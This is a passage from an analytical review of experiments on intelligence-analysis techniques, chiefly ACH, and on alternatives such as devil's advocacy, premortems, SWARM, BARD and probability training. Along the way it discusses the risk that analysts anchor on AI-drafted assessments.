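The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a shift of about 4 points away from the better-supported explanation to a shift of about 25 points toward it. ACH may have made anchoring slightly worse, had no effect, or reduced it by moving up to a quarter of all the points.

If the true benefit were 10 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four. The researchers would have needed almost 100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. So the study provides little evidence either way about whether ACH can reduce anchoring.

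Whitesmith's own experiment has the same weakness, which she acknowledged. She tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to Britain's intelligence community, using a case adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons. She looked for confirmation bias and for serial position effects, in which people give evidence more weight because it came early or late. ACH had no statistically significant effect on the share of participants who showed either.

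She calculated that the experiment had a 78 per cent chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), a 45 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, and a 23 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.3. Her result is therefore fair evidence against a large benefit, but weak evidence on whether there is a modest one.

She also thinks that the extra influence of early evidence in the MITRE team's study looks more like an order effect than confirmation bias, and that the team confused the two. If early material counts for more only because it is early, an agency could change the order in which analysts see reports, or hold back an AI draft until they have read the reports. But if analysts favour whatever fits their belief, a new order will help only until they have formed one.

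In Whitesmith's experiment, suspicion of deception most influenced how credible participants found a piece of information. Under the Cabinet Office's procedure, analysts judge credibility, but that judgement is not included in the score. A report could therefore count in full against a hypothesis even if the analyst thought an adversary had probably planted it.

### A larger trial with law students

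Sample size is less of a problem in a 2020 trial by Maegherman and colleagues, which Dhami and colleagues describe. In it, 191 law students read that a suspect might be guilty of an offence and then chose which further questions to investigate. Some questions could incriminate the suspect further and others could clear him. One group learned ACH, while the other received only information about cognitive bias.

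Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect, thought exonerating evidence more important than incriminating evidence, and lowered their estimate of his guilt after seeing the answers. The groups did not differ in their estimates of guilt. But since neither group favoured evidence of guilt, ACH had no bias to remove. Perhaps the warning about bias prevented it in the comparison group, or perhaps law students already know to look for evidence of innocence. A group that received neither ACH nor a warning would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

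Only about a third of the students who learned ACH said they had used the matrix, and on average they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100. Even if the matrix had helped everyone who used it, the group's average would have shown only about a third of the benefit. The result is still realistic for an agency, which can teach analysts ACH more easily than it can make them use it.

### The layout of the matrix

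Dhami and colleagues also tested whether the layout of the matrix matters. They gave 161 students and staff at a British university problems with the ratings already filled in, like those the Dutch analysts solved. One group saw the usual ACH matrix, another saw a matrix with each hypothesis in a row instead of a column, and a third read the same information as text.

On the problem designed to reveal confirmation bias, the reported statistics correspond to the following numbers of people who relied only on supporting evidence:

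| Layout | Relied only on supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| ACH matrix (hypotheses in columns) | 34 of 55 (62%) |
| Hypotheses in rows | 20 of 51 (39%) |
| Text | 37 of 55 (67%) |

The ACH matrix was hardly better than plain text. Swapping its rows and columns helped, possibly because people could read along a row and finish with one hypothesis before starting the next. About three-quarters of people in every group took credibility into account, regardless of the layout.

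The study tested the table, not ACH as a whole, since participants didn't learn the technique or have to rate any evidence. The researchers did not register their plan in advance, and they want others to repeat the study with more hypotheses and evidence. Still, an agency could swap the rows and columns of its matrices with almost no effort.

The comparison with the Dutch sample suggests that results from students may not apply to analysts. With the same ACH layout, 62 per cent of the university participants relied only on supporting evidence, against 19 per cent of the Dutch analysts and cadets, though the researchers classified the Dutch group on two problems instead of one. The university participants were 20 years old on average and 90 per cent female, while the Dutch participants were 32 on average and 80 per cent male. The Dutch group also did much better on a three-question test of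 whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind, averaging 2.3 correct answers against 0.5. A technique that helps the students a great deal could therefore help the analysts very little. The MITRE result gives some support to this possibility.

### Like-minded and mixed teams

*Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) reports an experiment on sharing ACH matrices. Twenty-seven students used ACH software called CACHE to study the Iowa explosion. Some worked alone and others worked in teams of three, whose members could view one another's matrices and exchange messages.

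The researchers first steered each student towards one explanation by assigning roles, such as Navy expert or FBI expert, and slanting the early evidence. In like-minded teams all three members leaned the same way, and in mixed teams each leaned a different way. Later evidence restored the balance, so by the end an unbiased reader would have given each explanation a probability of about 33 per cent. The table shows how strongly the students believed in the explanation they had been steered towards.

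| | After the first round | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded teams | 57% | 72% |
| Mixed teams | 56% | 47% |
| Working alone | 62% | 41% |

The like-minded teams became more biased even though they were using ACH and the evidence was now balanced. The mixed teams improved, but no more than people working alone. Members of both kinds of team complained of too little time, which may have cancelled out what they gained from one another.

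Each condition had only three teams, and teammates influence each other, so the nine people in a condition provide less information than nine separate individuals would. The difference in final belief was statistically significant, but a test covering all four rounds was not. Members of mixed teams could also see different evidence from one another in the middle of the experiment, so differences in outlook may not be the only explanation.

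*The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) suggests that the software may reduce bias, but the experiment can't show this because every participant used the software. People working alone might have moved towards 33 per cent without ACH, because they read the balanced evidence. The study does show that using ACH did not stop like-minded teams from becoming more confident in a view that the evidence no longer favoured. Colleagues who have all read the same AI draft could end up in a similar position.

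### Where the first view came from

Participants in these experiments did not get their first view from a machine. Tolcott's analysts started from their own estimate. In the MITRE study the anchor was the early evidence, and in the law students' trial it was a case file that pointed to guilt. An AI assessment is a finished conclusion, and if the system has a good record, the analyst may be right to stay close to it, which makes it harder to say how far she should move from it.

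The CACHE study comes closest to the case of an analyst reading an AI assessment, because the experiment gave the students their leaning. A role and some slanted evidence raised their belief in one explanation to almost 60 per cent. So people can become attached to a view that somebody else gave them, and an AI draft might have the same effect. But the students received the role and the evidence together, and Pirolli does not report how much each contributed.

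The students also relied on one-sentence interpretations that came with every item of evidence, which they were to assume an earlier analyst had written. The surviving computer logs show that members of like-minded teams opened an average of 35 items in full but added 39 to their matrices, while members of mixed teams opened about 46 and added 53. The students must therefore have rated some items from the interpretation alone. The researchers had not expected this, and a reviewer could not tell from a completed matrix which items the student had read.

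## Experiments on whether ACH improves accuracy

A technique can help analysts reach more correct answers without reducing a bias. In a trial in 2000, Folker counted correct answers and found a gain on only one of two problems. A later trial with 50 British analysts is much more informative because the researchers recorded how the analysts worked as well as what they concluded. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave, and Dhami and colleagues examined their written working.

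### The four-tribe problem

The analysts took part during their regular training. On average, they were 28 years old and had spent 14 months in the job. Trainers taught ACH to a randomly chosen half of them in a half-day session, and taught the other half after the experiment.

Each analyst read about a man captured in an invented region called Zuma and had to work out which of its four tribes he came from. For each tribe, they had 12 percentages, such as the share of members who are under 40, practise a religion or speak a language called Zimban. They also knew which of these 12 descriptions fitted the man, and could trust what he said because he had taken a truth serum.

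By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the man belongs to a given tribe is proportional to the tribe's share of the population multiplied by the probability that a member would match him on each clue. The four results are then scaled to add up to 100 per cent. This calculation assumes, as the researchers did, that the clues are independent.

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
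| Base rate (share of population) | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Probability from the clues alone | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| Probability from clues and base rates | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

The man is most probably a Conda. An analyst who went by the base rates alone would choose Dengo. One who used the clues perfectly but forgot the base rates would choose Acanda, the least likely tribe.

ACH does badly on this problem even when analysts apply it carefully. Suppose an analyst enters −2 where only 10 per cent of a tribe match the man on a clue, −1 where 25 per cent do, and no minus where 40 per cent or more do. Every tribe then scores −7, so she learns nothing about which one he comes from. In the trial, 20 of the 25 ACH users ranked at least two tribes equal, compared with 3 of the 16 people in the control group who gave a view on all four tribes.

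### How the analysts used the technique

The table shows what Dhami and colleagues found in the analysts' working. Some rows leave out people whose working was unclear.

| | ACH users | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 clues as evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Relied only on contrary evidence | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
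| Tested how far the conclusion hung on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH users overlooked fewer clues and checked their conclusions more often. But few of them used the base rates, and ACH has no step for considering them.

Only five ACH users ranked the tribes by contrary evidence alone, as they had just been taught, while nineteen also counted the supporting evidence. Dhami and colleagues think this was the better strategy because it uses all the information, and they seem to be right. But it means an agency can't assume that an analyst who says she used ACH followed the procedure. In an earlier study, army intelligence officers resisted using the procedure even after training and repeated instructions. The British defence ministry's handbook also departs from it by having analysts score how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis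 and add up all the scores.

Only one ACH user applied the rating scale consistently to every clue. Mandel and colleagues give an example of how inconsistent ratings can change the ranking of hypotheses. Three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more heavily against B. They all give A a score of −5, but they differ on how strongly an item must count against a hypothesis to deserve −2, so their scores for B are −6, −5 and −3. As a result, one analyst ranks A first, one calls it a tie and one ranks B first.

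Nine of the 25 ACH users gave a final conclusion that did not match their revised matrix. In the control group, all 16 people whose working could be compared with their conclusion were consistent. Heuer left the final judgement to the analyst, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. But an analyst with an AI draft could likewise complete the matrix, get one answer, and report the AI's answer instead.

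### Right answers and probabilities

About a third of each group chose the right tribe, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. With so few people, the results are consistent with the technique having any effect from a loss of about 24 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of about 29.

The analysts' estimates of how likely the man was to belong to each tribe are more useful. Mandel and colleagues measured how far these estimates were from the Bayesian answer. On average, ACH users were off by 26 percentage points per tribe and the control group by 21. Random numbers would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against. So a large benefit from ACH is unlikely, at least on this kind of problem.

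Both groups did very badly. An analyst who ignored the clues and copied out the base rates would have been off by only 9.5 points, and one who wrote 25 per cent for every tribe would have been off by 13.5.

Much of the error came from probabilities that were too high. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have summed to 100 per cent. On average they summed to 177 per cent among ACH users and 154 per cent in the control group. When Mandel and colleagues asked the same people only for the probabilities that he was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two figures summed to almost exactly 100 per cent. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, in which people give a possibility more total probability when it is split into named parts. ACH has analysts split the possibilities into named hypotheses but doesn't have them check that the probabilities sum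 to 100 per cent. However, this trial was too small to establish that ACH made the problem worse.

ACH also made no clear difference to how well analysts ranked the hypotheses, which matters because a defender could argue that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses rather than assign them probabilities. Mandel and colleagues correlated each analyst's ranking with the correct one, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average correlation was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it.

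ACH did help analysts recognise which clues mattered. After giving their probabilities, they rated how useful each clue was, and the researchers compared these ratings with a mathematical measure of how much the clue improves the odds of picking the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 for ACH users and 0.17 for the control group. An analyst questioning an AI draft needs this skill to find the few reports on which its conclusion depends.

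In the control group, people who rated the clues better also gave more accurate probabilities, but this was not true of the ACH users. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working along the rows teaches people to compare hypotheses on one clue at a time, but that the scoring rule then gives them a poor way to combine the clues. They had not predicted this result and want others to replicate it.

The control group also had guidance, which makes the trial a stricter test of ACH. Its members had instructions to consider the likelihood of every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic items and explain why they rejected the alternatives. Sixteen of them drew a matrix without being taught to. So the trial compares half a day of ACH training with a short paragraph that contains much of the same advice. Both may be better than no guidance, and the paragraph takes much less time.

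The experiment did not involve an AI system, but the results suggest how well ACH might work as a check on one. A computer can easily calculate the Bayesian answer. If a system had correctly told these analysts that the man was probably a Conda, 16 of the 25 ACH users would have had their own answer that contradicted it.

### Correcting and averaging the numbers

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the judgements after the analysts had finished. First they replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that summed to 100, which usually means subtracting an equal share of the excess from each probability. Then they averaged the corrected probabilities across analysts.

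Two hypothetical analysts working on the four-tribe problem each give figures that sum to 180, so the correction subtracts 20 points from each tribe's figure.

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 20 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 23 |
| First analyst, corrected | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 17 |
| Second analyst | 50 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 20.5 |
| Second analyst, corrected | 30 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 13 |
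| Average of the corrected figures | 15 | 20 | 35 | 30 | 6 |
| Bayesian answer | 8 | 15 | 46 | 31 | 0 |

The correction reduces both analysts' errors. Averaging their estimates helps further because the first analyst overestimated Dengo and the second overestimated Acanda. The correction does not always help. On this problem, it changes estimates of 20, 30, 40 and 30 to 15, 25, 35 and 25, which leaves the error at 8.5 points.

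With the real analysts, correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging across all 50 then cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61 per cent. Averaging across three people achieved most of the gain from averaging. Neither step requires knowing the right answer, which is a great advantage in intelligence work.

The 61 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. The average of many random answers approaches 25 per cent for each tribe, which is fairly close to the truth here. The 9-point error is also about what an analyst would get by copying out the base rates. However, averaging steadily improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes but not the ranking in the random answers, which is better evidence that the analysts knew something.

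Evidence from actual forecasting also favours pooling analysts' estimates. Mandel and colleagues cite a study of a classified American prediction market, which pools analysts' estimates and shows them the result. The study found that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis on the same questions. In a journal commentary, Mandel (2019) advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of that result and of the idea that pooling explains it, even though he favours pooling himself.

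Neither method would protect an analyst from a wrong AI assessment by itself. If an AI system gives probabilities that sum to 100 per cent, the correction leaves them unchanged, even if they are wrong. And if both analysts in the example had taken their figures from the same AI draft, the average would have matched the draft's figures. Averaging requires analysts to reach their judgements separately, before they read the system's conclusions.

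### When the evidence is uncertain

One objection to the British trial is that real intelligence does not come with exact percentages, a complete list of hypotheses and a truth serum, as the trial's task did. Both papers on the trial respond that there is no reason why ACH should help on ambiguous problems when it fails on a simple one.

That reply is only partly convincing. A matrix has little to organise when all the evidence fits on one page. It might be more useful when reports arrive over several months, and the ACH users did overlook fewer clues. The American tradecraft primer says ACH is highly effective with large amounts of data but cites no evidence, and a trial with 12 clues can't show whether that is true.

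*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* addresses another part of the objection by using vague and doubtful reports. The 227 participants were Canadian graduates recruited online, not analysts. In each of six cases, they judged whether someone who had sprayed graffiti was a gang member or a street artist. Their evidence was a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants, each graded for reliability on the scale that NATO intelligence staff use. The grades ranged from "completely reliable" to reliability that "cannot be judged". About half the participants worked through an ACH matrix on screen, which gave less weight to evidence they had marked as unreliable or irrelevant.

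These cases had no correct answer, so the researchers tested coherence. Before seeing any case, participants stated what probability they attached to "likely" and to each grade of informant. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75 per cent, and expects the best informant to be right 95 per cent of the time and the worst 55 per cent. The background check and the worst informant say street artist, and the best informant says gang member. The odds on a street artist are then

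(75/25) × (55/45) × (5/95) ≈ 0.19,

or a probability of about 16 per cent. By her own assumptions, she should be 84 per cent sure that he is a gang member. If she says 70, she has contradicted herself, whatever the truth is.

Participants' judgements of which answer was likelier matched their own assumptions only 65 per cent of the time, and ACH made no significant difference. The probabilities they gave were also too close to 50–50. Once scaled to sum to 100, they were an average of 13 points away from it, while participants' assumptions implied 33. ACH did not reduce this caution either.

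The researchers also included pairs of cases that were identical except that "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped. Within a pair, the probabilities given by ACH users differed by 22 points on average, compared with 18 points for participants who didn't use it. This difference was borderline statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from a procedure meant to make reasoning more uniform.

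If a participant thought a claim was as likely to be false as true, it should have counted equally for both answers. In the ACH matrices, such claims instead favoured the answer they named, with about 32 per cent of the weight of a completely trustworthy claim. An AI assessment of unknown reliability might gain influence in the same way, simply because it names an answer. However, the experiment can't show that ACH caused the error, because the control group filled in no matrix and people may make the same error in their heads.

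This study is also artificial, since participants had only a one-slide overview of ACH and hardly needed a matrix to compare two hypotheses against three items of evidence. Still, it makes it harder to attribute the earlier results to exact percentages alone.

### Clues that repeat each other

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' theorem into smaller steps. Neither technique improved accuracy or helped people cope with correlated evidence. As before, correcting and averaging the probabilities produced large gains in accuracy.

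*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* gives more detail on the ACH group, in which people playing the role of analysts judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their probabilities became less coherent afterwards. When averaged across people, the judgements from before ACH were more accurate than those from after it, and the gap widened as more people were included in the average.

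The experiment also included two clues that were perfectly correlated. If everyone in a tribe who wears a red scarf also wears a red belt, and vice versa, an analyst who has seen the scarf learns nothing new from the belt. ACH users tended to rate both clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The suggested explanation is that people notice that two rows look alike and copy the ratings across.

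In this experiment, filling in a matrix did not protect people from double counting and may have encouraged it. Analysts risk the same error if they give an AI assessment its own row when the system has read their reports. Telling them about the overlap may not be enough to prevent it, given what happened when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

### Whether a technique can do harm

Mandel and colleagues report that two of them repeatedly met a "nothing to lose" attitude among the people who teach and promote these techniques. Mandel and the psychologist Philip Tetlock reject that attitude in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018). They say it is certainly wrong to assume that judgements made without a structured technique must be intuitive and flawed, and probably wrong to assume that an imperfect technique is better than nothing.

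"Probably" fits the evidence fairly well. The strongest evidence of harm comes from the British trial, where ACH users neglected base rates. The difference, 3 against 13, is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet ACH users chose the right tribe as often as the control group did. The loss of coherence is less certain, because it appeared in the experiment with three hypotheses but not in the larger one with two. Nobody has shown that ACH leads working analysts to choose wrong answers more often, but it takes time to learn and use, and the trials give little reason to expect it to improve accuracy.

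The cognitive scientist John Wilcox and Mandel reached a similar verdict in their *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024). They found seven articles describing six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgement and may harm it, though some parts might be useful. They advise intelligence organisations not to require analysts to train in ACH or use it.

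Mandel worked on the British trial and both 2020 experiments, so he was partly reviewing his own work. Independent studies by the MITRE team, Whitesmith and the researchers who tested law students also found no reliable benefit from ACH, although they were mostly looking for bias. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 27 junior engineers by Kretz and others, in which ACH users did not consistently do better than people using two other techniques.

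A 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart concluded the opposite, that ACH was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues call this unwarranted, and the experiments available at the time hardly support it. There seems to be no published rebuttal of the 2024 review, and no accuracy trial from 2025 or 2026 with human participants. Recent work has turned to AI models instead. *Before the Action* (2026) includes ACH among 12 analytic skills that the models can choose to apply.

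## Experiments on devil's advocacy, flexible methods and training

Wilcox and Mandel advise agencies not to require ACH. The alternatives researchers have tested include having someone argue against the prevailing view, telling people to consider the opposite answer, using software to support group reasoning, and giving short courses in probability. Some of these did clearly better than ACH has. But many of the participants were students or volunteers, and some of the largest gains were in how well a report was argued rather than in whether its conclusion was right.

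### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) evaluated 12 techniques using a sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: devil's advocacy, brainstorming and ACH. His conclusions about the first two have held up better than his conclusion about ACH, and his own findings suggest why. Conflict tended to improve analysis, which favours devil's advocacy. Weighing evidence seemed to matter more than seeking evidence against a hypothesis, and ACH stresses the latter. His experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence gave a similar result on weighing evidence, but the group was too small to settle much.

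Psychologists have tested brainstorming by counting ideas, and their results favor having people work separately, which many offices don't do. Five people talking in a room produce fewer distinct ideas than five people working alone, partly because only one person can speak at a time. Coulthart also found that working face to face reduced creativity. Analysts would therefore do better to list hypotheses separately and then pool them. A longer list is more likely to include the true explanation, but these experiments don't show that people then choose it.

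Support for devil's advocacy comes largely from experiments on business decisions. In one that Charles Schwenk and Richard Cosier published in 1980, people made predictions using an expert's advice, and some also received a critique of that advice. A calm, objective critique helped more than a carping one. This setup resembles an analyst working with an AI draft more closely than most ACH trials do, because the view being criticized came from someone else.

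People assigned to disagree may have less influence than people who sincerely disagree. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people playing devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking, while the role-players tended to make people think of more support for what they already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a similar difference in 2002 among 201 employees and managers working in groups on a business case. Groups whose members had disagreed beforehand looked for information in a more balanced way, and appointing a devil's advocate was less effective.

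Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In a later experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, each member of a three-person group had different information about some job candidates, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups that disagreed at the start chose the best candidate more often than groups that agreed, even when no one in the disagreeing groups had initially favoured that candidate. The disagreement seems to have made them discuss the facts for longer and in more depth.

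An agency that appoints one analyst to argue against every AI draft should therefore expect less from her than from a colleague who reached a different answer unprompted. The same doubt applies to an AI system told to argue the other side. But real disagreement is hard to arrange, because fewer analysts may reach a different answer if they all read the draft first.

### The premortem

In a 1989 paper, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people asked to explain events gave more reasons when they treated the outcome as certain. Advocates of the premortem often claim that imagining a failure as if it had already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying its causes. That claim goes back to the 1989 paper, which doesn't show this because the researchers did not test whether the reasons were correct.

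Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 students a university's plan for a flu epidemic and compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan, such as listing its pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most. That is an improvement only if the students had been overconfident, and the experiment could not establish whether they had. An analyst who carried out a premortem on an AI assessment might likewise trust the assessment less, whether or not it was right.

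### Considering the opposite

In the classic experiment on this instruction, published in 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston recruited students with strong views for or against the death penalty. The students read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Without special instructions, students on both sides judged the study they agreed with to be better research, and ended up holding their views more strongly. Telling students to be fair and unbiased made no difference. The bias largely disappeared in a third group, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

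The contrast between the last two groups is useful to anyone writing guidance for analysts. Telling people to be objective gives them no method, and those who think they are already objective see nothing to change. The other instruction gives them a specific comparison to make. An analyst could apply it to an AI draft by asking whether she would find the same intercept convincing if the draft had cited it as evidence of an attack from the south.

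Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested a similar idea against anchoring in 2000. A researcher took an old car to 60 German car experts and mentioned a value of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks before asking what it was worth. The experts who heard the higher figure gave higher estimates. When the researcher also asked the experts for arguments against the figure, it influenced their estimates much less. The experiment is a good parallel to AI advice because the anchor was someone else's answer and the people judging it were professionals. However, the researcher introduced this request by saying that a friend thought the figure was too high or too low, so some experts may simply have taken the friend's opinion into account.

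Edward Hirt and Keith Markman showed in 1995 that explaining any plausible alternative, not just the exact opposite, can reduce the bias. But Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Their participants read about a historical conflict and listed ways it could have turned out differently. Those who had to think of ten found this hard and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. A form that requires an analyst to enter ten objections to an AI assessment could therefore make her trust it more.

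### A matrix without the minuses

Some researchers have kept ACH's matrix and dropped its scoring rule. In *Supporting Decision Making by a Critical Thinking Tool* (Schraagen, Eikelboom and Te Brake, 2005), 60 participants, mostly students, played crisis managers who had to decide whether an explosion in a road tunnel was an accident, an Al Qaeda attack or an attack by anti-globalists. Each scenario had 13 messages. One group only read the messages. A second saw a matrix listing the messages and the three possible causes. A third also coloured every cell green, yellow or red to show how far the message supported that cause.

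In some scenarios the early messages pointed to the wrong answer. The table shows how often participants chose the right cause, and how long they took across all scenarios.

| | Messages only | Matrix to look at | Matrix to fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early messages misleading | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Messages in mixed order | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| Average decision time | 102 seconds | 124 seconds | 191 seconds |

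Seeing the alternatives did not improve accuracy. People who rated every message did better where the early evidence was misleading, and they were less likely to cite neutral messages as support for their answer. This is more encouraging than the MITRE battleship experiment, but the evidence is weak because each percentage of right answers comes from only 20 people judging two scenarios. The 80 per cent was not significantly better than the middle group's 60 per cent, and the overall gain across both kinds of scenario was not significant either. Confidence was about the same in all three groups, so participants who filled in the matrix were not generally more doubtful.

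Asking people to map arguments in more detail can make the task harder. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues asked participants to diagram the claims and evidence in two articles, and the assumptions linking them, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme. The method helped with one article but not the other. Participants found the diagrams hard to draw, and those who read the same article drew very different ones.

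### TRACE and SWARM

In 2016 IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, launched CREATE, a programme to improve analysts' reasoning with structured techniques and online collaboration. The programme funded four university teams.

One of them built TRACE, a web application that supports the parts of an analysis without requiring people to complete them in a set order. The developers compared it with a step-by-step technique much like ACH and with unaided reasoning. American graduates recruited online worked on invented intelligence problems, and those using TRACE wrote better-reasoned answers than those in either other group. The developers concluded that flexible techniques may suit complex problems better than fixed sequences. TRACE may have helped partly because it lets an analyst who thinks of a new hypothesis while rating evidence follow it up at once.

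SWARM, from the University of Melbourne, relies more on rivalry. Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform* describes teams of 5 to 50 people who develop competing analyses of the same problem, refine them using one another's comments, and vote for the best. Members who don't want to write a full analysis can contribute sources or criticism.

*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) is unusually relevant because it reports a test with professional analysts. Groups working on the SWARM platform wrote reports that were better reasoned, by 1.37 standard deviations, than those analysts produced with their organisations' normal methods. If scores in both conditions follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average SWARM report would score higher than about 91 per cent of the ordinary ones. None of the ACH experiments found an effect close to this size.

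However, the analysts had new software, a new technique and teammates to criticise their drafts, so any of these could explain the gain. The developers also ran the test themselves. Pursuit's *Crowdsourcing security intelligence* reported at the time that an independent team was due to test all four CREATE systems. But so many volunteers dropped out that IARPA's evaluators ended the experiment without usable results.

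### Bayesian networks in teams

A third CREATE team, based at Monash University, anticipated this and paid its participants. In its system, BARD, people build a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The software then applies Bayes' theorem to the whole diagram.

Such a network can handle patterns that an ACH matrix can't. Suppose a military radio falls silent, and only jamming or a storm could have silenced it. Each has a 10 per cent chance of happening, they are independent, and either would be enough. The silence raises the probability of jamming to 0.10/0.19, or about 53 per cent. If the analyst then learns that there was a storm, the storm fully explains the silence and the probability of jamming falls back to 10 per cent. People often fail to make this second adjustment.

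*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes an experiment that began with 256 people, most of them in teams of six to nine using BARD. The other 58 worked alone with ordinary office software and had training in solving such problems on paper. Markers gave points for correct answers and for the reasons behind them. The teams scored higher on all three problems, by 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 times the standard deviation of the people working alone. The third problem required participants to recognise that some of the evidence overlapped. ACH users had handled overlapping evidence badly, and analysts face the same difficulty when an AI system has read their reports.

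When a team using software outperforms one person, teamwork alone could explain the difference. But the Monash researchers had also run a laboratory study in which individuals used either BARD or Microsoft Word. BARD users scored 0.8 standard deviations higher overall, and 1.4 higher when the researchers counted only answers to the explicit questions. So the software appears to improve accuracy even without teammates.

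That result is stronger than any in the ACH literature, but the problems strongly favoured the method. The researchers chose them because they suit Bayesian networks, and the instructions supplied the necessary probabilities. Real analysts have to estimate those probabilities, and a network gives no warning when the estimates are bad. If an analyst copies the probabilities from an AI draft, the calculation will tend to reproduce the draft's conclusion.

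### Better reasoning and correct answers

The TRACE and SWARM studies measured the quality of reasoning, meaning whether a report considers alternatives, explains its evidence and draws conclusions that follow. Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that this is a better test of a technique than accuracy, because outcomes are a poor guide to whether a probability estimate was sound. An agency can also grade a report's reasoning as soon as the report is written.

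But the grades are a guide to accuracy only if good reasoning tends to lead to true conclusions. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies this as one of three assumptions behind the American analytic standards. The others are that high marks go to good reasoning and that different graders can apply the standards consistently. But when 15 trained raters graded 64 reports using criteria based on the standards, individual ratings were unreliable, though the average of three or more raters was much more reliable.

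Quality of reasoning is only loosely linked to accuracy. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues showed people pairs of written arguments and asked which was better reasoned. Novices picked the argument for the more accurate answer 62.2 per cent of the time and experts 74.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A gain of 1.37 standard deviations in reasoning therefore can't be converted into a figure for accuracy, where the gain is probably smaller.

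AI makes the distinction more important because language models are good at writing orderly prose that mentions alternatives and states assumptions. If an analyst pasted such prose into her report, the report could earn high marks even though she had deferred to the AI on every important judgment.

### Training in probability and forecasting

Training can start with how an analyst sets out the numbers. In the earlier example, 19 out of 20 troop build-ups are exercises, and forward fuel dumps are four times as likely before an attack. Many people find it easier to picture 100 build-ups. Five precede attacks, and four of those have fuel dumps. The other 95 are exercises, and 19 of those have fuel dumps. So four of the 23 build-ups with fuel dumps, or about 17 per cent, precede attacks.

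Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer showed in 2001 that people can learn to do this in under two hours, and that they retain it better than people taught to put numbers into Bayes' formula. In 2015 Mandel gave 43 intelligence analysts brief instruction in structuring such problems. Afterwards their probabilities came closer to summing to 100 per cent and to agreeing with Bayes' theorem. He tested them immediately and had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the training addressed neglect of base rates and incoherent probabilities, the two weaknesses that ACH did not reduce in the trial with British analysts.

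The best evidence on accuracy comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as elections, treaties and military clashes. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in each of the four years. The training included starting from base rates, averaging different estimates and reviewing past errors.

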